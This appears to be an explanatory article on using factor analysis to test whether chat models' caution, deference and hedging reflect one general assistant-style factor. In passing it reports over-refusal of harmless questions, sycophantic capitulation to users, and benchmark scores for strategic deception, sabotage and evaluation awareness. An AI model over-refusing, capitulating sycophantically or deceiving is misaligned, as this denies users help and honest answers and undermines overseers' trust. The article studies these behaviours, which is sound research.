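# Factor analysis of chat models' behaviour and the search for a general assistant-style factor

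## The hypothesis and the statistics it needs

Factor analysis is a statistical method that explains the correlations among many measurements using a smaller number of unobserved variables, called latent factors. Psychologists developed it in the early twentieth century to study test results. Researchers have since applied it to large language models, treating models' scores like people's test results. They first studied abilities such as reasoning and, more recently, behaviour.

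Chat models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, behave quite differently from one another. Some refuse more requests, some agree more readily with users, and some qualify nearly every answer. These habits may be unrelated, or they may all reflect a general assistant style that a model has more or less of, depending on how much training it received as an assistant.

### From base model to chat model

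Developers train a chat model in two stages. In pre-training, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, treats an instruction as text to complete. Given the line "Write a poem about the sea", it may well continue with a second exercise, as if the line came from a worksheet. Post-training is all the later training that turns the base model into an assistant. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) makes the same division, and counts "mid-training", an extra round of training on a smaller and usually specialised body of text, as part of pre-training.

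Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The next stage is preference training, in which people or other models compare pairs of answers and the training makes the preferred kind more probable. Developers can do this through a separate reward model that scores answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) or directly from the pairs (direct preference optimization, or DPO). Many recipes then add reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answer, for instance by running a unit test on the model's code. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, describes the stages as teaching form, then taste, then judgment. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents a family of open models that went through all these stages.

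The amount of post-training is hard to measure, because a developer could double the length of a recipe without adding any examples of refusal. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) puts the amount of data in current pipelines on a par with the whole pre-training of GPT-3, but little of that data need concern refusing or hedging. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the Olmo 3 recipe, counts 2.1 million example answers and 150,000 preference pairs. CoCoNot, one of the recipe's safety datasets, supplies 10,957 of the example answers, or about half of one per cent. The open recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) has eight stages, of which the first seven build general capability and tool use and the last is RLHF.

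### Caution, deference and hedging

Caution is the tendency to refuse, warn or choose the safer option when a request or decision might cause harm. Suppose a user asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. One model names bleach and ammonia and explains that they give off a toxic gas. A more cautious model declines because the answer could help someone make a poison. This is an over-refusal, since the question only resembles a harmful one, but refusing to help with an actual poisoning would also count as caution.

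Deference is a model's tendency to follow the user's or operator's instructions, framing or opinion instead of its own judgment. In a scenario from *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026), a model has criticised the finances of a user's business plan, and the user replies by mentioning experience at a startup accelerator. A deferential model withdraws the criticism, although the user has offered a credential but no new evidence. Researchers call this kind of deference sycophancy.

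Hedging is the tendency to qualify answers, express uncertainty or decline to commit. Asked whether cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, a hedging model answers that it seems not to, that research is limited, and that it may depend on the person, while a plain model just answers that it does not. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) grades hedging from 0 to 4 and lists "in some cases" and "it depends" among its markers. Its grading guide does not count total capitulation as hedging, because telling users that they are completely right is deference and contains no hedge.

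Refusing a harmful request scores as both caution and a failure to defer, so measuring the two on the same prompts builds a negative correlation into the data. A single answer can also be cautious without hedging. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classified model refusals and found 90% of them explicit, with no hedges from any model. This is limited evidence against a common factor, because the hypothesis concerns differences between models. A model that refuses often and bluntly might still hedge more than other models when it does answer.

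### Two claims

The hypothesis of an assistant-style factor contains two claims, and it is easy to confuse the evidence for them. The structural claim is that one latent factor accounts for the correlations among caution, deference and hedging across models. The causal claim is that more post-training raises a model's score on that factor.

The structural claim, that one factor accounts for the correlations, could be true even if that factor doesn't measure the amount of post-training. Suppose firms with cautious lawyers ask for more refusals, more compliance with the customer and more qualifications, while bolder firms ask for less of all three. One factor would then account for the correlations very well, but it would reflect company policy, and two models with the same amount of post-training could sit at opposite ends of it.

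In the reverse case, suppose that post-training raises every behaviour a little, so that its amount correlates at 0.3 with each test. If nothing else connects two tests, this shared influence makes them correlate at only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If two refusal tests then correlate at 0.6 with each other but at 0.09 with the tests of deference, something besides post-training links the refusal tests, and a single factor cannot reproduce the pattern. Models with more post-training would still score higher on everything, but not because they were higher on a single general factor. The causal claim would still hold as a claim about the average of the three behaviours.

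A general factor could be useful in practice. Petrova and Burden, who report a general factor of good conduct across 24 models, argue that a few well-chosen tests could then stand in for many, and that training one property may shift others. The first benefit requires only stable correlations, but the second requires the factor to correspond to something inside each model. They concede that their correlations could come from developers applying similar training across several objectives. In that case, training only one behaviour might not change the others.

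### The one-factor model

Picture a table with one row per model and one column per indicator, an indicator being any single score such as a refusal rate. Rescale each column to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that a value of 1 means one standard deviation above the average model. The one-factor model then splits every score in two:

x_j = λ_j η + ε_j

Here x_j is a model's score on indicator j, and η is its position on the latent factor, on the same kind of scale. The loading λ_j gives the strength and sign of the relation between the indicator and the factor, and ε_j is the part of the score specific to that indicator, including measurement noise. Shalizi (2016), in *Factor Models*, notes that the rescaling loses no generality and that the substantive assumptions are that the ε terms are uncorrelated with the factor and with one another. Any correlation between two indicators must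 therefore come through η.

The correlation between two standardised indicators is the average of their product. Multiplying out the equations for indicators j and k gives

λ_j λ_k η² + λ_j η ε_k + λ_k η ε_j + ε_j ε_k

Over all models, η² averages 1 and the other three terms average 0, which leaves λ_j λ_k. So if a refusal test loads 0.8 on the factor and a hedging test loads 0.5, the factor model predicts a correlation of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 between them. Each squared loading is the share of that score's variance that the factor explains, which is 64% for the refusal test and 25% for the hedging test.

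In practice researchers know the correlations and have to work back to the loadings. If a third test, of deference, loads 0.6, it should correlate at 0.48 with the refusal test and at 0.30 with the hedging test. Researchers can then use the three correlations to recover the refusal loading as √(0.40 × 0.48 / 0.30) = 0.8. But three correlations are just enough to determine three loadings, which leaves none to check the model against, so one score each for caution, deference and hedging can barely test the structural claim.

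A weak check remains, because no loading can exceed 1. If all the loadings are positive, each of the three correlations must be at least as large as the product of the other two. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) applied this bound to three measurements of one trait: the models' descriptions of themselves, ratings by people and ratings by other language models. The correlation between self-descriptions and human ratings was 0.18, below the required minimum of 0.32, but with 25 models the shortfall was within sampling error. Tests of this kind have little power with only dozens of test-takers.

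With four indicators there are six correlations and only four loadings, so the model can fail. It requires that for any four indicators

r_ij × r_kl = r_il × r_kj

where r_ij is the correlation between indicators i and j. Statisticians call this the tetrad equation. Both sides equal the product of all four loadings. If a fourth test loads 0.7 in the example above, every way of pairing off the four tests gives 0.168.

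The method goes back to 1904, when Charles Spearman's *General Intelligence* compared schoolchildren's standing in classics, French, English and mathematics with their musical talent and their ability to tell similar tones apart. All the correlations were positive, from 0.40 to 0.83, a pattern now called a positive manifold. They also nearly satisfied the tetrad rule. The correlations of classics with pitch (0.66) and English with music (0.51) have a product of 0.337, while those of classics with music (0.63) and English with pitch (0.54) have a product of 0.340. The remaining pairing fits less well, at 0.312. Spearman inferred that one common function lay behind all these abilities, although the chief correlation in this group rested on only 22 children.

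Shalizi calls it logically fallacious to infer a single factor from the fact that the tetrad equations hold. A single factor implies the equations, but they can also hold for other reasons, so a good fit doesn't show that the factor exists. A bad fit is more informative, because it is evidence against a single factor. When later psychologists gave larger batteries of tests, they found that the equations failed by more than sampling error could explain, and they added more factors.

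### What would count for and against each claim

The structural claim requires several indicators of each behaviour and loadings that share a sign. The equations allow negative loadings, so a single factor could raise caution, lower deference and still fit perfectly. That factor would be real, but it would not be an assistant style in which all three behaviours rise together.

Together, the causal and structural claims predict how strongly the amount of post-training correlates with each indicator. If the amount of post-training correlates at ρ with the factor and affects the indicators only through the factor, it must correlate at λ_j ρ with indicator j. With ρ = 0.5, the refusal test above should correlate at 0.40 with the amount of post-training and the hedging test at 0.25.

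| Claim | Observations in its favour | Observations against it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Tests of all three behaviours correlate positively, even with different prompts and graders | Correlations between the behaviours are near zero or negative |
| Structural | The tetrad equations hold within sampling error | Tests of one behaviour correlate with each other far more than one factor allows |
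| Structural | The pattern recurs in new models and survives adjustment for general capability | The pattern depends on one developer's models |
| Causal | Successive checkpoints of one base model rise on all three behaviours | One behaviour rises while another falls, or the rise stops early |
| Causal | Each indicator tracks the amount of post-training in proportion to its loading | Base models already show the behaviour to the same degree |
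| Causal | Extra post-training raises the factor with all else equal | The content of the training data matters and its amount does not |

Studies of single behaviours cast some doubt on the causal claim. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured how often Olmo 3 models gave unsafe answers to requests from SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark, at each stage of training. The rate fell from 39.0% in the base model to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning. It then rose with preference training and was 3.9% after the final reinforcement learning. Nearly all the change came with supervised fine-tuning, so caution, at least in this model family, seems to increase in one step rather than gradually with more training.

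Comparisons that start from a base model are also unreliable. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) gave models 2,000 posts in which a web community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and counted how often each model sided with the poster. One base checkpoint did so 0.2% of the time and another 99.7%. These scores don't measure deference, because base checkpoints gave almost the same verdict whatever the post described. The difference between such a score and a chat model's score has no clear meaning, so it is better to compare models that have all had some post-training.

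There may be two kinds of deference, with different origins. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), base models already lean towards a claim in the prompt, and lean further when its source is more credible. Abandoning an answer because the user pushes back appears only with post-training. The causal claim fits the second kind much better than the first.

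There is also direct evidence that training one behaviour can change another. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) trained three models to be more sycophantic and then sent them harmful requests with a line of praise or emotional pressure attached. Refusals fell by 7.8 percentage points in the smallest model and by 25.3 and 27.7 in the two larger ones, so caution fell as deference rose. Ordinary post-training might still raise both, since it includes refusal training that this experiment left out, but the result makes it hard to assume that their loadings share a sign.

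## Choosing the models and the behaviours to measure

A poor choice of chat models or indicators can lead a factor analysis to produce a general factor where there is none or hide a real one. The main difficulty in choosing models is that a few companies make most of the well-known ones.

### Counting independent models

Standard significance tests for a correlation treat every model as an independent draw, but models from one developer tend to share training data, refusal policies and sometimes a base model. If a developer releases a large model and a small one trained in nearly the same way, the small one adds little evidence about whether caution correlates with hedging in general.

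Cameron and Miller (2015), in *A Practitioner’s Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, give a rough rule for the size of the problem. They state it for the slope of a regression line, which equals the correlation when both variables are standardised. Suppose caution and hedging are in fact unrelated. Any sample of models will still show some correlation by chance, and the grouping by developer multiplies the variance of that chance correlation by about

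1 + (m − 1) ρ_x ρ_y

Here m is the number of models per developer, ρ_x is the correlation between the caution scores of two models from the same developer, and ρ_y is the correlation between their hedging scores.

The rule follows because a correlation is an average of products of standardised scores. If the models were independent, the variance of the correlation would depend only on the variance of each product. But the products for two models from one developer also vary together, with covariance ρ_x ρ_y if the behaviours are unrelated. Each model shares its developer with m − 1 others, which gives the second term. The grouping adds no variance if either ρ is zero.

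Petrova and Burden tested 24 models from nine developers, an average of 2.67 per developer. If both within-developer correlations are 0.7, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 1.67 × 0.49 = 1.82, so the 24 models provide as much information as 24 / 1.82, or about 13, independent ones. This raises the correlation needed for significance at the usual 5% level from about 0.40 to about 0.55.

The value of 0.7 is an assumption, but a plausible one, since the overall good-conduct scores that Petrova and Burden publish imply a within-developer correlation of about 0.78. Other measures may give lower values. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 models and scored the models on the main dimension of their answers. The scores ran from −10.34 to 8.05. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34,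 so two models with nearly the same name differed by more than half the range.

Developers also contribute unequal numbers of models, which further reduces the effective number of independent models. Cameron and Miller correct for this by, in effect, replacing m − 1 with the average number of siblings per model. In Petrova and Burden's sample, three developers supplied four models each, three supplied three each and three supplied one each, so the average is 2.25. The rule then gives about 11 independent models instead of 13.

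Adding more models from the same companies helps less and less. With both correlations at 0.7, models from nine equally represented developers could never provide more information than about 18 independent models (9 / 0.49). Cameron and Miller also warn that the usual corrections work poorly with few groups, where "few" can mean anything from under 20 to under 50. Nine developers is well below that, so even the corrected figures are rough.

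### Repeated runs and near-duplicates

The simplest form of double counting is treating several runs of one model as several models. Contreras pooled repeated runs in the main analysis, then checked the result by averaging each model's 15 runs into a single row. The two analyses were compared using Tucker's congruence, which equals 1 when two columns of loadings are proportional. By convention, values of 0.95 or more mean that two factors are the same. All five factors had congruences of at least 0.99, so noise between runs had not produced them. The check does not address the resemblance between models from the same developer.

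Near-duplicates are especially common on public leaderboards. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) applied factor analysis to over 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open models on six tests of abilities such as mathematics and instruction following. Many entries are fine-tunes, merges or compressed copies of a few base models. Hardy and colleagues call this pseudo-replication, and it makes estimates look more precise than they are and biases the factor structure towards the model families with the most entries.

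The contributor accounted for 8.6% of the variance in scores, the architecture for 4.2%, and the deployment type, which includes the kind of post-training, for 1.9%. Differences in difficulty between benchmarks accounted for another 43.1%, but these are the same for every model and cannot affect correlations between models. Contributors account for about 15% of the remaining variance. After an adjustment for model size, the contributor's share was 7.8%, barely more than the 7.7% for architecture, deployment type and their interaction combined.

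"Contributor" here covers who submitted a model, how well they documented it, whether it is still available, and unrecorded differences in training. The 8.6% is therefore not the effect of any company's methods, and it concerns ability, so it may not carry over to caution or hedging. Still, it shows that a model's source can matter more than its architecture. When Hardy and colleagues included contributor effects in their estimates of each model's general ability, the ranking changed most at the top. Only one model from the original top 1% stayed there, although about 90% remained in the top tenth.

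### Leaving out one family at a time

Researchers can check whether a factor depends on a single developer by repeating the analysis once per developer, each time leaving out all of that developer's models. For each repeat, they recompute the correlations, extract the factors again and compare the loadings with the original ones. If leaving out one company's models makes a factor disappear, the factor probably reflects something specific to that company.

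In Petrova and Burden's sample of 24 models, for example, Anthropic's three models rank first, second and fourth on overall conduct, and Mistral's three rank last. These six models account for about two-thirds of the variance in the overall scores. Two behaviours could correlate strongly across the sample mainly because Anthropic's models do well on both and Mistral's do badly.

Economists use a similar procedure, the cluster jackknife, which computes a standard error from the variation among such refits. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, report that it usually gives the most reliable tests of the three common methods they compare, though it can be too conservative. The researcher must still know the groups and assume they are independent of each other. Both requirements can be hard to meet with chat models, because one company may fine-tune another's base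 model. The resulting model belongs to one family by developer and another by lineage, so it makes sense to run the refits with each grouping.

Refitting a factor analysis with some data left out tests only whether the factors depend on that data. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) left out one type of task at a time and reran everything, including the selection of indicators. Most factors survived, but one fell to a congruence of 0.61 without the software-engineering tasks. A factor could pass this test and still depend entirely on one developer's models. Plisiecki and colleagues resampled questionnaires to put intervals around their models' scores, which likewise does not test the effect of choosing different models.

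Researchers can also study each lineage separately. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) used prompts, examples and further training to make 73 to 89 variants of each of three starting models. Three factors recurred in separate factor analyses of the three sets, with congruences of at least 0.92. This design keeps differences between companies out of the correlations. However, it shows which behaviours change together when someone alters a model, and the differences among released models could follow another pattern.

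### Missing scores and base models

Missing scores can shrink a sample substantially. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) started with 192 models and eight safety benchmarks. Of these models, 169 had complete responses on all eight benchmarks, but 35 of those had at least one answer that the automatic judge failed to score. That left 134 models for the factor analysis, 30% fewer than at the start.

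Losing answers matters more if the loss depends on the behaviour under study. A cautious model may decline to answer a questionnaire item about its feelings, and a researcher who treats the refusal as missing data discards the most cautious models. Plisiecki and colleagues treated unusable answers as missing and estimated each questionnaire's weights from models that had answered every item. In four of their 135 analyses, fewer than five models had done so. If a refusal is an instance of caution, it is better to record it as one. When answers are missing for technical reasons, a statistical model that estimates each item's difficulty can place chat models on a common scale even if they answered different items.

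Base models cause a different problem, because they widen the range of scores. If caution and hedging are unrelated among chat models, but a fifth of the sample consists of base models that score three standard deviations lower on both, the correlation across the whole sample is about 0.59. A general factor would appear, but it would only separate base models from chat models.

Excluding base models removes this artefact, but it may also remove real variation. If post-training does raise all three behaviours, much of the rise may come early, and a sample of finished chat models will contain little of that variation. It makes sense to test the structural claim on chat models alone and keep base models for the causal claim, which concerns the change from base to chat. Even then, a base model's score is useful only if the test measures the same behaviour in base and chat models, and the earlier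 verdicts on web posts show that it may not.

### Choosing the indicators

Each of the three behaviours needs at least three indicators, the minimum for determining the loadings on its own factor. Nine indicators give 36 correlations, 9 between indicators of the same behaviour and 27 between indicators of different behaviours. The structural claim depends mainly on the 27, while the other 9 show whether the indicators of each behaviour have something in common.

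The indicators of one behaviour should also come from different kinds of test. Scores on three sets of harmful requests with the same format and grader may correlate because of the format. The following set would avoid most of that overlap. In it, a high score always means more of the behaviour, whether or not that is desirable.

| Behaviour | Test | A high score means that the model |
|---|---|---|
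| Caution | Plainly harmful requests | Refuses more often |
| Caution | Harmless requests that look harmful | Refuses more often |
| Caution | Choices between a safe and a risky action | Takes the safe action more often |
| Deference | A user disputes a sound assessment without new evidence | Gives way more often |
| Deference | Harmless instructions that conflict with the model's advice | Follows them more often |
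| Deference | One dispute, described from each side in turn | Sides with whoever is asking |
| Hedging | Factual questions with settled answers | Adds more qualifications |
| Hedging | Requests for a forecast or a recommendation | Declines to commit more often |
| Hedging | Explanations of ordinary topics | Uses more words of uncertainty |

The deference tests contain no harmful requests, so no refusal counts towards both refusal and deference. The hedging tests use questions that nearly every model will answer, because on borderline requests a slightly cautious model may add warnings while a very cautious one refuses. Hedging would then rise with caution at first and later fall. Questionnaire scales could supplement these tests but not replace them, because models' self-reports often don't match their behaviour.

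### Reliability

An indicator is reliable if repeating it would give the models much the same scores. Unreliable indicators can hide a general factor because noise weakens the correlations between them. The expected correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If caution and hedging truly correlate at 0.50 and both indicators have a reliability of 0.70, the observed correlation will be about 0.35.

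Researchers often estimate a test's reliability with the split-half method. They divide its prompts at random into two halves, score every model on each half and correlate the two sets of scores. Each half is noisier than the full test, so the Spearman–Brown formula corrects the correlation r to 2r / (1 + r). A correlation of 0.54 between halves implies a reliability of 0.70 for the full test.

A test can have high split-half reliability without measuring a general habit. For example, a model might consistently hedge on medical questions but never on legal ones. To measure stability across tasks, researchers can correlate models' scores on one kind of task with their scores on another. It also helps to calculate the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of variance that lies between models rather than among a single model's answers. The ICC is 0 when models do not differ and 1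 when models differ but each one always behaves the same way.

Zhao and colleagues combined these three checks in a filter for agent records, which log an AI agent's messages and actions step by step. They gathered 345,667 records and sampled 27,803 of them, covering 80 models and 12 types of task. A language model labelled each step with actions such as planning or reasoning. These labels yielded 211 features, such as how often planning follows evaluation. Another 107 features were counts of word types, such as pronouns or words of certainty.

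Before filtering, the researchers used a regression to remove the average effects of the task and of the harness, the software that gives an agent its tools. The regression also included a term for each model. Without these terms, the estimated effect of a harness used mostly by one model would have included the effect of that model's habits.

| Check | Minimum | Reason for the threshold | Features left of 318 |
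|---|---|---|---|
| Split-half reliability within a task | 0.70 | Convention in psychological testing | 179 |
| Average correlation between tasks | 0.30 | Human behaviour is rarely more consistent than this across situations | 118 |
| Share of variance between models (ICC) | 0.10 | Conventional medium effect | 79 |

The last two thresholds can be low because they apply to single tasks and single records, and averaging removes much of the noise. If differences between models account for only 10% of the variance among single records, a model's mean over 30 independent records still has a reliability of about 0.77. The sample averages nearly 350 records per model.

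Passing the filter doesn't show that a feature measures what its name suggests, because a labeller that makes the same mistake every time also produces very reliable features. A human annotator and the labelling model agreed poorly on 56 steps, with a kappa of 0.30 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The model found planning in 22 of the steps, while the human found it in 11.

Many of the features also overlap because of how they are defined. Of the 31 action features that passed, 20 involve the planning or reasoning label. If a model plans at nearly every step, planning will often follow evaluation, follow reflection and appear early in the record. Those features will correlate because they all reflect one habit, and a factor analysis will find a factor behind them. This is a good reason to take indicators from separate tests.

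The published scores also allow an accidental check on reliability, because Claude Opus 4.5 seems to appear in them twice, once with a release date in its name and once without. The two entries differ by three standard deviations on a factor for negations and words such as "always". If they are the same model, the gap must come from something other than the model, such as the tasks and harnesses behind each entry.

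### Scoring for desirability

Most safety benchmarks give high scores for good behaviour, but the assistant-style hypothesis concerns the direction of behaviour, such as whether a model is more or less cautious. Refusing a harmful request and answering a harmless one are both desirable, but refusing is more cautious. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues scored their over-refusal test so that answering counted as success, and the scores correlated at −0.67 to −0.77 with two tests of refusing harmful requests. Counting refusals instead makes these correlations positive and leaves their size unchanged, because models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones.

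In that case the researcher can reverse the sign. This is harder when a grader has merged several considerations into one mark. Petrova and Burden's judge scored all 37 behaviours from 1 to 5 for good conduct. Models earn high marks for resisting the user in the sycophancy scenarios and for accepting the user's valid corrections in the corrigibility scenarios, so deference lowers one score and raises the other. The general rubric also lists "slight hedging" among the flaws of an answer that earns a 4, so the scoring penalises hedging on every behaviour.

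A general factor in such data describes how well models behave by the benchmark's standards. It is poor evidence for an assistant style, and some of the data are evidence against one. On Petrova and Burden's factor, sycophancy resistance loads 0.89 and refusal of harmful content loads 0.66. Reversing the sycophancy resistance score to measure deference changes its loading to −0.89, so models that score higher on this factor tend to be more cautious and less deferential to users.

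### One judge for every test

A single AI judge can create a general factor. Suppose caution, deference and hedging are unrelated, but 30% of the variance in every score comes from the judge's bias for or against a model's general style. All the scores will then correlate with each other at 0.30. They will satisfy the tetrad equation exactly, and each will load √0.30, or about 0.55, on a factor that reflects only the judge's bias.

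Petrova and Burden used Claude Opus 4.5 as their judge. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with people's scores on 50 conversations, and at 0.72 and 0.77 with those of two judge models from other companies on about 450. After adjusting for how generously each judge scored, they found almost no favouritism towards Claude models. But the judges may still agree partly because they share a taste for a certain style. The judge and the human raters also often gave similar scores for different reasons. Their overlap on which specific faults were present was only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would be expected if both were scoring partly on a general impression.

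Using different judges for different tests reduces this risk, but tests that still share a scoring method may form a factor for that reason alone. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues kept each benchmark's own scoring procedure. Only two of the eight, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, scored answers by searching for set phrases, and those two formed a separate factor. The factor may reflect something about the requests, but the shared scoring method is an equally simple explanation.

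A better design has at least two judges score every test, then correlates one judge's caution scores with another's hedging scores, so that a single judge's taste can't inflate the correlation. Tests that need no judge, such as multiple-choice decisions, are a useful further check.

### Scores at the ceiling

A test that nearly every model passes cannot correlate much with anything. The table compares some of Petrova and Burden's easiest and hardest behaviours. The range is the gap between the highest and lowest model scores.

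| Behaviour | Average score (1–5) | Range | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation awareness | 4.83 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Corrigibility | 4.60 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Self-preferential bias | 4.58 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Sycophancy | 3.07 | 2.44 | 0.89 |
| Long-horizon sabotage | 3.12 | 3.68 | 0.93 |
| Strategic deception | 2.96 | 3.68 | 0.96 |

The easy tests have much lower loadings. These behaviours may have little to do with the general factor, or the models may differ so little on them that standardising the scores mostly magnifies noise. Only harder scenarios could distinguish between these explanations. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the loadings, though, since resistance to prefill attacks, in which someone writes the start of the model's answer for it, is hard for most models and still loads only 0.49.

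Researchers usually drop items on which all models score the same, as Petrova and Burden did, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues too. This loses no information about differences between models. But items on which all but one or two models agree remain, and they can make an indicator's correlations depend on those unusual models. A pilot run on a few varied models would show which tests need harder or more ambiguous prompts.

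### When more is not better

The one-factor model assumes that an indicator rises or falls steadily with the factor. This assumption is reasonable for ability, since greater skill at mathematics does not normally lower a mathematics score. It often fails for a propensity, meaning a tendency to behave in a certain way. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) models propensities for which both too little and too much lead to failure.

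Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average winnings are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. A reckless model picks the third and an overly risk-averse model picks the first. Success therefore requires a level of risk aversion between a lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u, and the probability of success is

P = A × σ(a(θ − b_l)) × σ(a(b_u − θ))

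Here θ is the model's risk aversion, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The first curve rises as θ passes the lower limit, and the second falls as θ passes the upper one. The slope a sets how sharply the curves change, and A scales the peak to 1. If the upper limit moves to infinity, the second curve is always 1, and the formula becomes the standard model for ability tests, in which more is always better.

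In the example the limits are −3 and 1, so the best value is −1. Three models with risk aversion of −4, −1 and 2 would succeed about 17%, 100% and 17% of the time, given the published adjustment to the slope and a starting value of 1. The correlation between risk aversion and success is then exactly zero, even though risk aversion fully determines success, so a factor analysis of such scores would not detect the propensity.

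Factor analysis could also find too many factors. If one test rewards low caution and another rewards high caution, their scores will correlate negatively, while a test that rewards moderate caution may correlate with neither. All three scores depend on the same propensity, but no single set of loadings describes that relationship properly across the whole range of caution.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested the model on risk aversion, extraversion, a preference for red over blue, and the tendency to give opinions on things one doesn't know about. They pushed six families of models towards each extreme and used GPT-4.1 to estimate the limits for each question. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on others, and predictions improved when they added measures of ability. Because the researchers induced the differences, the results are weaker evidence of how much released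 models differ on their own.

For caution, deference and hedging, a simpler way to avoid most of the problem is to count what the model does instead of judging whether it did well. The best refusal rate may be a moderate one, but a more cautious model should still refuse more often. Plotting each indicator against the others will show whether any curved relationships remain.

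## Extracting factors and deciding how many there are

After collecting the scores, a researcher correlates the indicators, extracts factors and decides how many to keep. Depending on the software's settings, the same data can produce one general factor or three separate ones.

### The correlation matrix

This example uses invented numbers. It has six indicators, two tests for each of three behaviours. Tests of the same behaviour correlate at 0.6, and tests of different behaviours correlate at 0.3.

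| | Caution 1 | Caution 2 | Deference 1 | Deference 2 | Hedging 1 | Hedging 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Caution 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Deference 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Deference 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hedging 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Hedging 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |

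We call this the grouped matrix and compare it with a uniform matrix, in which every pair of the six indicators correlates at 0.36, the average correlation in the grouped matrix.

A single factor with all six loadings equal to 0.6 reproduces the uniform matrix exactly. No single factor can reproduce the grouped matrix, because it violates the tetrad equation. For the two caution tests and the two deference tests, the product of the two within-behaviour correlations is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, while the product of two correlations across behaviours is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

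### Checks before extraction

Researchers usually check first that the indicators are correlated enough to be worth factoring. Bartlett's test compares the observed correlation matrix with one in which every correlation is zero. With 50 models, the test statistic would be about 79 for the grouped matrix and 55 for the uniform one, and any value above 25 is significant at the 5% level.

The Kaiser–Meyer–Olkin measure (KMO) compares the correlations r with the partial correlations q, which are the correlations that remain between two indicators after adjusting for all the others:

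KMO = Σr² / (Σr² + Σq²)

A value near 1 means that many indicators share the same variance, while a low value means that the indicators are mostly related in isolated pairs. The grouped matrix scores 0.71 and the uniform one 0.86, both above the minimum of 0.6 that researchers commonly accept. Zhao and colleagues obtained 0.89 for their action features and 0.70 for their word-count features, and factored both sets.

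Passing these checks shows only that the indicators are related and gives little evidence of how many factors relate them. Bartlett's test also treats near-duplicate models as independent observations, so a leaderboard full of fine-tunes will pass it easily.

Both checks fail when there are more indicators than models. Petrova and Burden scored 24 models on 37 behaviours, so some columns of scores must be exact weighted sums of other columns. The partial correlations are then undefined, and the software either reports a singular matrix or alters the matrix without warning so that it can continue. The usual remedy is to average related indicators before factoring.

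Another option is to factor the indicators in separate batches. Zhao and colleagues analysed 31 action features and 48 word-count features separately across 80 models, so each analysis had fewer features than models. However, this meant they could not find a factor that linked what the models did to how they wrote.

### Components and factors

Many studies begin with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the weighted sum of the indicators that varies most across models, with the squared weights adding up to 1. It then finds the most variable sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The variances of these sums, or components, are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, and they add up to the number of indicators. Digman (1997), writing about human personality, complained that researchers often blur the distinction between these components and factors.

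In the grouped matrix, the first component weights all six indicators equally and has an eigenvalue of 2.8, so it accounts for 2.8 / 6 = 46.7% of the variance. The next two components contrast one behaviour with another, such as caution with deference, and have eigenvalues of 1.0 each. The last three are differences between two tests of the same behaviour and have eigenvalues of 0.4 each.

The uniform matrix has one eigenvalue of 2.8 and five of 0.64, so its first component also accounts for 46.7% of the variance. Revelle and Wilt (2012) explain in *On when a factor is a general factor* that when indicators correlate positively, the size of the first eigenvalue just reflects their average correlation. A first component that explains nearly half the variance is therefore equally compatible with one factor and with three.

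Components also include variance that the indicators don't share. If six indicators were uncorrelated, each component would account for 16.7% of the variance. In the uniform matrix, each indicator loads 0.68 on the first component, which would imply correlations of 0.47 between indicators, but the actual correlations are 0.36.

Factor analysis models only the shared variance. It replaces each 1 on the diagonal of the correlation matrix with the indicator's communality, which is the share of its variance that the common factors explain. Nobody knows the communalities in advance, so principal axis factoring, the method Zhao and colleagues used, starts with a guess and improves it. The first guess is the share of each indicator's variance that the other indicators can predict, which is 0.27 in the uniform matrix. Extracting one factor and squaring its loadings gives a new estimate of 0.34. Repeating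 this gives 0.357, and the estimates soon settle at 0.36, the square of the correct loading.

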